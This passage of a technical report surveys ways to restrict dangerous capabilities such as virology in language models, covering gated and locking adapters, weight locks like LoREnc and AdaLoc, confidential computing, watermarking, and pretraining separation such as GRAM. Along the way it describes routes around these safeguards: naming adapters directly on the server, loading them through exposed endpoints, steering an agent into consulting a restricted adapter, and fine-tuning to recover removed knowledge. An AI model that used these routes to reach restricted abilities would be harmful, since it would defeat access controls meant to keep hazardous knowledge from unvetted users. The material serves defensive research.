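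Deleting a locking adapter should unlock the feature, because the base model underneath is unchanged and has the ability, though He and colleagues did not test this. Their system relies on the provider keeping the weights private, and they note that people with access to a model's weights have used fine-tuning to reactivate locked features in earlier systems.

A fault that leaves an adapter unattached therefore has opposite effects in the two designs. A vetted laboratory without its virology adapter gets a worse answer and complains, whereas an unvetted user without the locking adapter gets the full ability and has no reason to report it. The company could use both designs, with a gated adapter for its new data on viral strains and a locking adapter for the base model's textbook virology. It would have to test the combination, since vetted users would need the locking adapter removed whenever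 the virology adapter was attached.

### Paths around the gate

A gate works only if every request passes through it. In many systems the gate and the model are separate programs, and the program that runs the model applies whichever adapter the request names. Shekar and Krishnan, for example, run their 30 adapters on vLLM, and their router selects an adapter by writing its name in the request. Anyone who can send requests directly to vLLM can name any adapter themselves. vLLM also provides a list of available models that includes the adapters.

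vLLM's commands for loading and unloading adapters are another way in. If an operator enables them, the server accepts them at two web addresses, or endpoints. A load command gives the location of an adapter file and a name for it. Somebody who can reach that endpoint could load the virology adapter under a new name that the company's access rules don't mention. The manual's warning about this feature therefore rules out any server that takes such commands from customers.

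Software agents complicate the check further. *Adaptive Minds* has a second mode in which the base model breaks a problem into steps, consults several adapters and writes the final answer. The adapters receive their questions from the base model rather than the user. If the system treats the base model as a trusted user, an unvetted customer could get virology advice by making a request that leads the base model to consult the virology adapter. To prevent this, the system has to pass on the customer's identity with every step and check it each time.

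Text and cached data produced with the adapter can also reach users whom the gate denies access. A vetted researcher may share a conversation with an unvetted colleague, or the server may reuse a cache that it computed with the adapter attached. Such conversations and caches need the same access rules as the adapter.

### When an identity check is sound

None of these problems is peculiar to language models. Banks and hospitals have long had to control who can open which records, and their systems don't depend on guessing what a request means. An identity check on an adapter can be just as reliable if the company meets these conditions:

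- The server establishes who is asking from an authenticated account, and never from a claim in the prompt.
- It checks permission for every request and every adapter that an agent consults. He and colleagues attach their locks once, at login, which would leave a customer's access unchanged until the session ended.
- It attaches no restricted adapter unless a rule allows it, so that an unknown name or a failed check leads to the base model.
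- Only the gate can send requests to the program that runs the model, and only administrators can load adapters.
- Caches, saved conversations and agents' notes have the same restrictions as the adapter that helped to produce them.
- The adapter file stays on the company's servers, where staff access is limited and, ideally, the stored copy is encrypted.

Under these conditions, an unvetted user can't reach the adapter by rewording a prompt, because the wording doesn't affect whether access is granted. Someone who steals a vetted laboratory's password can still reach it, as can a malicious member of that laboratory. Separate accounts for each person and a record of who used the adapter would help the company trace misuse and close the right account.

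## Revoking an adapter after copies have been handed out

The virology company can revoke a laboratory's access to a hosted adapter by closing an account or replacing a secret key. Neither step affects a copy the laboratory has downloaded. To revoke that copy, the company would have to stop the file from working on a computer it doesn't control.

### What survives withdrawal

Suppose the company stops offering the adapter after a year. Its former customers may still have, or be able to make, any of these:

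- The adapter file itself.
- A merged model that includes the adapter.
- A second model trained on the adapter's answers. It contains none of the adapter's weights, so a laboratory that only ever used the hosted service can make one from the answers it saved.
- A new adapter trained on similar data, which requires nothing from the company. Lv, Xiahou and colleagues (2025), in *LoRAGuard*, trained adapters for image styles on about 10 pictures each, though they note that language tasks usually need more data. If the base model already has the ability, bringing it out again can be cheap.

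A company that never hands out the adapter file avoids having copies it can't control and models with the adapter merged into their weights, unless someone steals the file. It still can't prevent customers from training a model on saved answers, or anyone with suitable data from training a new adapter.

### Breaking the base model

An ordinary adapter is a poor way to control access to a model because the base model works without it. In *LoREnc*, Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026) therefore damage the base model and supply the missing part through authorised adapters. They designed the method for phones and other devices whose owners can inspect the stored weights.

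The company computes a singular value decomposition of each protected matrix W, as in TinyLoRA, and removes the strongest components, usually four. These components sum to a low-rank matrix L, and the company distributes only the remainder, W̃ = W − L. Ahn and colleagues prove that removing the strongest components changes W more than removing any other set of the same size.

An authorised adapter has to supply L as well as its own update, so its product becomes L + BA. Anyone who got hold of this adapter could repair the base model, so the company splits it too. It decomposes L + BA, holds back the four strongest components as a restoration key K, and distributes the rest as the "encrypted" adapter E. A random rotation of E's two factors leaves their product unchanged but hides a regularity that would show that someone had used LoREnc. An authorised device adds the parts together:

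W̃ + E + K = W + BA

In a small example, W multiplies the first input number by 10 and the second by 1, and the adapter adds 2 to the second multiplier. The company removes one component instead of four.

| Part | First multiplier | Second multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model, W | 10 | 1 |
| Distributed base model, W̃ | 0 | 1 |
| Encrypted adapter, E | 0 | 2 |
| Restoration key, K | 10 | 0 |
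| Total with the key | 10 | 3 |
| Total without the key | 0 | 3 |

On the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, removing four components from each matrix reduced the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, from 0.267 to 0.118. With the key, five adapters scored the same as on the undamaged model to three decimal places. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 120 for GPT-2 and by about 8,800 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 when no authorised adapter was present, and did not change when one was. The extra computation was under 1%.

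Four components are not always enough. A compact image model called Sana still drew recognisable dogs and aeroplanes until the researchers removed 16.

They also tried to repair the damaged Stable Diffusion model by fine-tuning it, with one pass through the data.

| Training examples | CLIP score | Share of the lost score recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.137 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.159 | 28% |
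| 10,000 | 0.211 | 62% |
| 100,000 | 0.231 | 76% |

LoREnc may not stop a determined attacker from getting a usable model, since three-quarters of the lost score was regained in a single pass. Ahn and colleagues, however, conclude that it prevents meaningful recovery. Removing 64 components limited recovery to about 41% with 100,000 examples, but made part of the model run 28% slower on a phone.

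The small example also shows a problem with using LoREnc for a virology adapter. In that example, the encrypted adapter is exactly the original adapter, and the key is the missing part of the base model. Both should be nearly true in a real model whenever L is much larger than the adapter's update. Someone with the undamaged base model could then attach the encrypted adapter to it and get most of the benefit without the key. The paper's tests of unauthorised use all started from the damaged base. LoREnc could therefore help a company whose base model is secret, but not one that built its adapter on a public model such as Llama.

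Ahn and colleagues claim that their method resists known ways of recovering weights in practice, but they do not claim a formal cryptographic guarantee. Their scope excludes leaked keys and physical side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as power use.

### A key made from the model's own weights

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaLoc, which uses some of the model's own weights as the key instead of an adapter. The company ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights, takes the weights of the top 5% as the key, and sets them to zero in the copy it distributes. Restoring the original values unlocks the model. To adapt the model to a new task, the company retrains only the key weights, so it can send customers a new key without replacing the other 95% of the model.

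On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, an image classifier locked this way got 88.9% right with the key and 1.0% without it, which is what guessing would give. Three earlier locks stopped working after the model's owner fine-tuned it for this task, and copies without the key scored between 76% and 87%.

AdaLoc also resisted repair better than LoREnc did. By fine-tuning the locked model on up to 20% of the data, an attacker reached 6.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100. On two easier ten-category datasets, the attacker reached 26.6% and 28.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. Wang and colleagues did not test attacks that prune the model, add adapters to it or train a new model from it. For those, they relied on the analysis of an earlier lock.

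All of these models classified images or short texts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a text-generating model may spread its abilities more widely across its weights, which could make a small key less effective. A key containing 5 per cent of the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model would also take up about 0.8 GB, while Wang and colleagues put the protected memory on a typical device at around 10 MB. A rank-4 LoREnc key for the same model would take up about 21 MB.

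### Why withdrawing the key is not enough

A customer who unlocks a model once can save the unlocked weights. Ahn and colleagues point out that authorised users never receive the original W, but adding the three parts gives them W + BA, a merged virology model. With AdaLoc, writing the key back gives them the complete network. If the company later refuses to issue keys, new customers can't unlock the model, but saved copies still work.

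Several saved copies may expose even more. An earlier attack, Spectral DeTuning, recovers a base model's weights from several merged models built on it. LoREnc resisted this attack when the attacker had only the distributed files, but customers who had each saved an unlocked model could pool their copies and try the attack on them.

Wang and colleagues list key revocation as future work, but AdaLoc lets a company stop sending updates to a customer it has dropped, leaving that customer on the old version. In the virology case, the customer would miss data on new strains but keep all the knowledge already in the model.

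### Decrypting only inside a protected processor

The objection assumes that customers can read the weights once their machine has decrypted them. Confidential computing aims to prevent this. The hardware sets aside a protected area, or enclave, whose memory is closed to the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a company can use one to run a model at a customer's site without sharing the weights:

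1. The company encrypts the weights and gives the customer the encrypted file.
2. The customer's machine starts an approved program in the enclave. The hardware computes a hash of the program and signs it, producing an attestation document.
3. The program sends this document to the company's key server, along with a temporary public key.
4. The server checks the signature and the hash. If they show an approved program, it encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
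5. The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave, answers questions with them and never sends them out.

The customer can copy the encrypted file but can't decrypt it without a key from the company's server, so the company can revoke the model by having the server refuse the next request. But a program that is already running still has the weights in memory, and the customer could keep it running with the network unplugged. To prevent this, the program would have to request permission again at intervals, timed by a clock that the customer can't turn back, and erase the weights if it got no reply.

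Companies already sell systems of this kind. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes a design for running private models on customers' own premises while the model's owner keeps control of the weights. Buck reports in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* that Google has a preview version of its Gemini models that runs under NVIDIA's protection wherever customers keep their sensitive data. The protection no longer has to slow a model much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that a well-configured system answered requests only 1% to 3% more slowly, although poor settings slowed it by 30% to 40%. They work for a company in this business, and they measured speed but did not test whether the protection holds.

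Some tools are less mature. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the standard's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

### What the company then has to trust

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list many ways in which an enclave could fail. To rely on one, the virology company has to trust that:

- The processor, the graphics chip and their software really do isolate the enclave. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted even in the graphics chip's memory, but *CloakLM* (2026) describes them as plaintext there, behind access controls. In that case, a flaw in those controls could expose them.
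- Nobody has stolen the private keys that sign attestation documents. A thief could use them to pass off a malicious program as the approved one.
- The approved program has no bugs that leak weights, and nobody tampered with it or with the tools that built it.
- The key server follows the right rules, and only trustworthy people can change them. If the company finds a flaw in an old version of the program, it has to withdraw that version's access, or an attacker can run the old version on purpose.
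- Nobody gets in by physically attacking the machine.

Anthropic says in its post *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* that not all AI chips fully support this protection yet, and that it relies on its computing providers to secure their data centres. The virology company can't rely on a hospital for the same security, because the hospital controls the building and is the customer the company may want to cut off.

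If the enclave holds only the adapter, which is much smaller than the model, the customer can see each vector x that goes into the adapter and each result BAx that comes out. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 linearly independent examples determine BA, apart from rounding, and a few long conversations would probably supply them. The layers around the adapter therefore need protection too, unless the program disguises the data it exchanges with them. Phones have too little protected memory to hold a whole model, so TZ-LLM, a system described in *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), decrypts layers as needed.

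An adapter's small size also makes it easier to steal. Anthropic is considering limits on how fast data can leave a server that holds decrypted weights. At 1 MB per second, a 16 GB model would take about four and a half hours to extract, but an 84 MB adapter would take 84 seconds.

### Detecting a copy

If a copy gets out, a watermark may help the company recognise it. Lv and colleagues' LoRAGuard trains an adapter to give a preset response to a secret trigger. In their language test, the adapter judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and adding "rdc" to a review made it answer "negative". The company can check a suspect model just by sending it questions, without seeing its weights.

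People who copy adapters often combine them with others, which can mask a simple watermark. LoRAGuard therefore trains the watermark with a changing selection of other adapters attached. It also adds a second trigger that works if someone subtracts the adapter from a model instead of adding it, as people do to make a model unlearn something.

On the language model, both triggers worked every time when the stolen adapter was merged with three others. With nine others, one trigger still worked every time and the other worked 68% of the time. But accuracy on the reviews had fallen from about 94% to 59%, so the stolen adapter was not much use. On Stable Diffusion, the watermark still worked nearly every time with six others merged in. It also survived further fine-tuning, and mostly survived the deletion of 90% of the adapter's weights.

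A single "negative" is weak evidence, since any model sometimes misclassifies a review. But suppose the company adds the trigger to 20 clearly positive reviews and the suspect model classifies all of them as negative. Even if a model without the watermark got each one wrong half the time, independently, this would happen by chance only about once in a million tests. Such a result is good evidence that the suspect model contains the watermarked weights. It doesn't show who leaked them, unless the company gave each customer a different trigger. The company should also be able to prove that it chose the trigger before the dispute began.

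Lv and colleagues did not test whether the watermark carries over to a second model trained on the adapter's answers, and nothing would put the watermark in a new adapter trained on similar data. The company also has to find a suspect model that it can query, which it can't do if a laboratory runs its copy in private.

When the company finds a copy, it can ask the website hosting it to take the file down, or sue the person who posted it. But anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep using it.

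## Keeping a capability in separate parameters from pretraining onward

Deleting the virology adapter restores a base model whose weights may already encode a lot of virology, and the company can't recall copies it has handed out. If it pretrained its own model, it could try to keep virology out of the main weights. It would train those weights, called the core, alongside a separate virology module, attach the module only for vetted laboratories, and give everyone else the core alone.

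The case for this design is an argument with three premises:

1. With the module off, the model's output depends only on the core weights.
2. The core never learned from the capability's data.
3. The remaining data does not teach the capability.

If all three are true, the core had nothing to learn virology from, so the ability is absent rather than just switched off. An adapter trained on Llama satisfies the first premise, for the same reasons that detaching it restores Llama exactly. But the company did not control what Llama learned during pretraining, so it can't rely on the other two.

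### Leaving the data out

Data filtering needs no module, because it leaves the capability's data out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter dropped every document with two or more terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests.

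The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of papers related to biological threats. The filtered models showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within several hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that uses low-rank adapters to scramble how a model processes dangerous text.

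In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents from the training data. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 as much training compute to predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model. When they filtered whole documents, it needed about 1/30 as much. After being trained to answer questions, the token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

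Filtering out a broad subject can therefore leave a model with almost none of the related capability, but results for narrower targets are less encouraging. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the research so far that filtering a whole field of science gives durable protection, but filtering niche scientific topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity does not. It also cites a study in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws the same contrast between broad domains and narrow behaviours.

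One difficulty is finding all the relevant data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents. A filter that catches nearly everything also removes a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. If a collection contained 40 million tokens of virology, missing 2% would leave 800,000 tokens in the core's training data.

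### Gradient routing

During training, an algorithm called backpropagation computes a gradient for every weight, which shows how to change that weight to reduce the model's error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these gradients depending on the data. In their code, a layer's output a becomes

x = mask × a + (1 − mask) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The output is therefore a whatever the mask is. With a mask of 1 the layer learns as usual, and with a mask of 0 it learns nothing from that example.

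The expand, route and ablate method removes a capability in three steps. It adds neurons to a small model, trains the model so that chosen data mainly updates those neurons, and then deletes them. A little further training on other data repairs some of the damage from the deletion. The first test used children's stories and targeted those that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland.

Filtering resisted relearning best when the researchers labelled every target story. When they left some unlabelled, gradient routing removed the capability more thoroughly than filtering, even after they retrained the model on 64 of the target stories. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

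A larger test, on a 0.7-billion-parameter model, routed just 20 virology-related tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons initially raised the loss by 1.94 on general web text and by 1.69 on biological-threat papers. After 32 steps of repair on web text and an attempt to restore virology with two documents, the loss was still 0.03 higher on web text and 0.18 higher on the papers. The increase on the papers was nearly as large when the loss excluded the 20 routed tokens, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words. But using only two documents is a very weak test of whether someone could restore the capability.

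Cloud and colleagues use the term "absorption" for the spread from labelled to unlabelled data. In their explanation, routing labelled data builds useful features in the chosen part of the network, and those features also help to predict related unlabelled data. Because the model already predicts that data fairly well, training does less to build the same features elsewhere.

The effect appears in a simple model trained with squared error to output 1. Its output is c + m, where c comes from the core and m from the module. Each step that trains both parts changes c and m by the same amount, until they add up to 1. If labelled data has already raised m to 0.9 while c is still 0, training both on unlabelled data adds 0.05 to each, so the core outputs 0.05 with the module off. A filtered model has no module, so the same unlabelled data would raise c to 1.

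Absorption can occur only if the module is running when the model processes unlabelled data. This could explain why Cloud and colleagues saw no absorption in DEMix, an earlier design in which only one module per layer runs at a time. An adapter added after pretraining has the same drawback, because it doesn't exist when the base model learns from the unlabelled data.

### Localising knowledge in 2025

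Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking, reserves some neurons and attention heads for the restricted subject. On text labelled as restricted, it computes all the gradients normally, then discards those for the other weights, so only the reserved weights are updated. The 2024 version interrupted backpropagation partway, which disturbed more of the model's learning. On text labelled as harmless, the model runs with the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole model.

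To measure how much Spanish the rest of the model learned, the researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage, the ratio of the second token count to the first, was therefore about 0.7%, compared with 100% by definition for filtering. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, although all of these are tiny by current standards.

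Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly, by measuring the gradients that Spanish text produced when nothing was masked. Relative to their size, the reserved weights changed much more than the other weights, as the theory predicts. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages. They suggest that the direction of the updates also matters, and leave that question open. Absorption reduces what the core learns from missed data, but the second premise requires that the core learn nothing from it.

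A more realistic test removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, so a medical article could contain a lot of biology without being labeled as biology. One comparison model was trained without biology articles, and another without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science articles. At any given level of general performance, selective masking left the model worse at biology than either kind of filtering. Selective masking made training on general knowledge about 5% to 6% less efficient.

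The researchers then fine-tuned each model until it matched an unfiltered model on biology.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million |
| Filtering biology only | 85 million |
| Filtering biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The masked model may resist relearning partly because it is slightly weaker overall. Shilov and colleagues compared it with an earlier checkpoint of the biology-only filtered model that had equal general performance, and the two relearned at the same rate in the later stages.

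### GRAM's modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this approach to several capabilities at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds small feed-forward modules beside the main one in every layer. For an input h, the layer outputs

E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + mₙEₙ(h)

E₁ is the core's feed-forward part, which is always on. Each other E is the module for one capability, and each m is 1 or 0. The data's label determines which modules run during training, and the operator chooses which ones run afterwards, so the model never selects them itself.

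In the main experiment, the core had about 800 million parameters and each module had 49 million. The researchers treated papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in the programming language Lisp, as four restricted capabilities. Lisp stood in for specialised or private code.

| Batch | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| General data, 80% of the time | Core | Core |
| General data, 20% of the time | Core and one random module | Core and that module |
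| Virology, half of the time | Core and virology module | Core and virology module |
| Virology, the other half | Core and virology module | Virology module only |

The second row trains the core to work with or without modules. In tests on stories, a core that never ran with a module on general data during training did worse whenever one was attached, while a core that always ran with one came to depend on it and did badly alone.

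The third row is a deliberate exception to the second premise. Half of the virology batches train the core, so GRAM separates restricted data less strictly than an adapter on a frozen base does. In the example with c and m, if the core takes part in half of the updates, c rises half as fast as m, and c stops at 1/3 and m at 2/3. Switching off the module would then leave a third of the ability.

Roland and colleagues allow restricted batches to update the core because this improves the model when the module is on. On stories, when restricted batches never updated the core, the model scored 0.88 on the restricted topics with their modules on and 0.69 with them off. When restricted batches always updated the core, it scored 1.04 with the modules on and 0.89 with them off.

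### Measuring what remains

These scores are compute ratios. Researchers train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and record its loss on each subject during training. They fit a curve to those losses and find the point at which the baseline matched the tested model's loss. The compute ratio is the fraction of the baseline's full training completed by that point.

Suppose the baseline's loss on virology after s steps is 6 × s^(−0.1), which gives 2.39 after 10,000 steps. If another model has a loss of 2.51 with its virology module off, the baseline reached that loss at about 6,000 steps, so the compute ratio is 6,000/10,000, or 0.6. The other model's loss is only 5% higher than the baseline's final loss because loss falls slowly late in training. A compute ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that the model answers 60% as many virology questions. If the capability were fully absent, the ratio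 would be close to 0.

Even perfect filtering doesn't achieve this. Roland and colleagues obtained these averages with a 26-million-parameter model on a set of children's stories, with four topics restricted.

| Method | General stories | Topic kept | Topic removed | Removed, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
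| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A model trained on data with all stories about aliens filtered out can still predict most of the words in one, because it has learned English and how stories work. The third premise therefore does not quite hold. A method is worth using if it comes as close as possible to filtering without needing a separate training run for each combination of capabilities.

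### Low-rank adapters did as well when the labels were complete

The 800-million-parameter test used 16 billion tokens of general data from educational web pages, code and scientific papers. Each restricted subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general data included ordinary papers in the same format as the restricted ones, so that the model couldn't get better at predicting virology papers just by learning their format.

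The GRAM paper also compares its modules with low-rank adapters. A base model was trained on the general data alone and then frozen, and one adapter was trained for each restricted subject, with general data mixed in. The adapters had a rank of about 128 and the same number of weights as GRAM's modules. This setup differs from putting an adapter on Llama because the base model had never been trained on the restricted collections.

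GRAM and the adapters both performed close to data filtering on general text, retained capabilities and removed capabilities. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, one trained on none of the four restricted subjects and four trained on one each. GRAM and the adapters used no more compute than a single run.

The recovery test trained each model for up to 200 epochs on 512 passages (about 0.5 million tokens) from a removed subject. GRAM and the adapters again performed about equally well. MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the restricted text, had seemed to remove the capabilities, but fine-tuning reversed most of its effect.

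Half a million tokens is roughly 60 scientific papers, assuming about 8,000 tokens per paper. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with about 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues say their test models a limited adversary, and they expect that one with substantially more data or computing power would recover the capability at least partially.

The test also demanded little of the adapters' capacity, because each adapter had more weights than its subject had training tokens. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that low-rank adapters may fall behind with longer training. In a separate comparison using 100-million-parameter models, they built GRAM's modules as low-rank adapters and replaced the ordinary adapters with small feed-forward modules. Neither change had much effect, so the differences between GRAM and the adapters seem to come from when and how they are trained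 rather than from the shape of the extra weights.

Neither method kept all virology out of the core, because each text was labelled by its source collection, so an educational web page about influenza counted as general data. Rathi and Radford chose the same web collection for their medical experiments because it contained enough biomedical text to teach a model the subject. This may be one reason they found a much larger effect from filtering, although they also measured it differently, against separately trained models of different sizes.

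### Missing labels and several modules at once

GRAM did better than the adapters when labels were missing. In a test with 400-million-parameter models, the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data. The filtered model and the adapters' base model had to treat all the unlabelled text as general data, so they learned the restricted subjects from it. GRAM trained on the unlabelled text with the core and every module switched on.

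With all the restricted capabilities removed, GRAM's average compute ratio on them was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters (lower is better). GRAM was slightly worse on general text, where higher is better, at 0.96 against 0.99. Absorption would explain the lower ratio on restricted capabilities, since modules that had specialised on labelled virology could take up more of the learning from unlabelled virology. Roland and colleagues have not tested that explanation directly in GRAM. To get good results in this experiment, they also had to shrink the core and make the modules much smaller, so a company couldn't count on the same advantage with the standard settings.

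The second difference appeared when the operator switched on several capabilities together. GRAM's virology score was the same whether the virology module ran alone or with the other three, but attaching all four adapters lowered performance on every subject. Separately trained adapters interfered with each other similarly in *PermDoRA* and *Permissioned LLMs*. Roland and colleagues don't yet know why GRAM's modules worked together even though training had never switched them all on at once.

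Four modules that can be included in any combination give 16 versions of the model, so one laboratory could have the virology module alone and another could have both the virology and nuclear physics modules. On the story data, the method still worked with 20 modules, although the scores for removed topics rose somewhat.

If the labels are reliable and each customer needs one restricted subject, the virology company would gain little from GRAM. It could train a base model on filtered data and add adapters, which would keep the restricted data out of the shared weights and let the company add new subjects later. GRAM becomes more attractive if the labels are poor or customers need several subjects at once.

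### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, training each model on about 20 tokens of general data per parameter. Each model kept only one restricted subject, virology. As the models grew, the scores for the removed subjects fell further below the baseline, while general performance stayed about the same. GRAM and the adapters produced results close to those of data filtering at every size.

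The researchers suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by getting better at general language, which it can learn from other text. A larger model gets more of its improvement from specialist knowledge, so leaving out the specialist data hurts its performance more.

Larger models also seemed to resist recovery better, but the recovery test always used 0.5 million tokens. That was about a fifth of the data for each restricted subject at 50 million parameters, and only about 0.2% at 5 billion. The trend therefore doesn't show how well a large model would resist an attacker with a proportionate amount of data.

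The results at 2 and 5 billion parameters come from single runs, so how much they would vary is unknown. GRAM's virology score at 5 billion, with the module on, was also unexpectedly high, which extra training data may explain. In the smaller GRAM runs, updates from general data had mixed into the modules' training, and the researchers compensated by showing the model restricted data three or four times as often. For the 5-billion run they fixed the mixing but kept the extra data. A small check at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. The fix raised GRAM's score on retained capabilities from 0.75 to 1.11 and left its score on removed capabilities almost unchanged.

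In the same check, the removed capabilities scored 0.69 with GRAM and 0.61 with adapters. This difference is expected if GRAM's core learns something from restricted batches, but each score again comes from a single run.

### Experts that data owners train themselves

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shared weights frozen, as adapters do, but adds much larger modules. It is designed to let organisations contribute to a model without handing over their data, and withdraw later. Each organisation takes the same public 7-billion-parameter model and trains its own copy of the feed-forward layers, called an expert, alongside the original public expert, which stays frozen. This teaches the new expert to work with the public one, and so indirectly with other organisations' experts.

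A router then chooses among the experts for each token. It has a separate vector for each expert, so the operator can withdraw an organisation's data by deleting that organisation's expert and the vector for it. The full model has 37 billion parameters and eight experts, one of which is the public expert. Each expert has about 4 billion parameters, roughly 100 times as many as the rank-16 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

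The experts combined well. On mathematics, the full model scored 48.5, compared with 53.1 for the mathematics expert and 8.2 for the public model. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little. They did not report trying to restore the removed ability by fine-tuning.

Deleting an expert removes every weight that its owner trained, which satisfies the first premise. The public model never trained on the owner's data, which satisfies the second. The third premise is less certain to hold because another owner's data may teach the same thing. An expert trained only on educational texts scored 13.6 on mathematics, so removing the mathematics expert would still leave the model with more mathematical skill than the public model had.

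An optional last step also weakens the separation. The operator can tune the router on public documents chosen to resemble each owner's private data, which adjusts all the experts' vectors together. If one owner later withdraws, the other experts' vectors still reflect that tuning. A strict withdrawal would require repeating the tuning without that owner or skipping it from the start. Skipping it lowered the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3.

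Owners may also worry about people extracting private text from an expert. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether any of ten continuations was a near copy of the original. The mathematics expert alone produced a near copy for 1.6% of documents, the full model for 0.7%, and the public model for 0.1%. The public model had never seen the documents, but it could still reproduce a few because some openings make the following text easy to predict.

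### Abilities that overlap

The third premise, that the remaining data does not teach the capability, is the hardest to establish. Cloud and colleagues note that general biology includes much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Casper and colleagues say it is an open problem whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has passed as harmless.

In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) looked for natural divisions between subjects in three ordinary models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each of 939,008 neurons, they measured how its activity was divided among four groups of subjects: quantitative, biomedical, humanities and social science, and elementary science. A neuron equally active for all four groups would have a share of 25% for each. No neuron had a share above 60% for any group, and for 99% of neurons the largest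 share was below 39%.

A simple classifier could still tell which subject a question belonged to from the models' internal activity more than 85% of the time. But switching off the neurons that most favoured one subject also harmed performance on the others. The models represent the subject, but they don't handle each one with a separate set of neurons.

Languages and code gave a different result. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had a share above 60% for English, Spanish, Chinese or code. Switching off the 2% of neurons that most favoured Chinese in one model raised its loss by 8.58 on Chinese and 0.01 on English. Armstrong and colleagues think this is because languages use different tokens, so their training data updates different weights, whereas biology and physics share most of their vocabulary.

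Even the code neurons also affected mathematics. Switching them off lowered scores on school mathematics problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than switching off random neurons did. On one model, part of that gap arises because switching off random neurons raised the score, which is probably noise in a test of 150 problems.

These findings suggest that a core trained on cell biology, genetics and medicine will learn much of what virology requires. Filtering out all three subjects would make the third premise more plausible but the public model much less useful. The findings don't prove that GRAM can't separate subjects, because Armstrong and colleagues studied models that weren't trained to separate them, and their method may have missed some relevant neurons.

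### Tests still missing for GRAM

Roland and colleagues measured every capability by loss, which averages over all tokens in a text. Loss usually tracks performance on real tasks, but it doesn't show whether someone could use the model to plan an experiment. In a few sample sentences, switching off a module mainly affected specialist words such as "latency" and "viral" and left grammar intact. This is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues chose the sentences as illustrations.

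They also tested the models before any instruction tuning, which might strengthen or weaken the separation, especially if it included virology questions and updated the core. Rathi and Radford's results are somewhat encouraging for filtered models. Their token-filtered models still lacked medical knowledge after instruction tuning. After further training to refuse medical questions, the models trained with the medical tokens fully hidden refused about twice as often as unfiltered ones. Nobody has shown similar results for GRAM after instruction tuning or refusal training.

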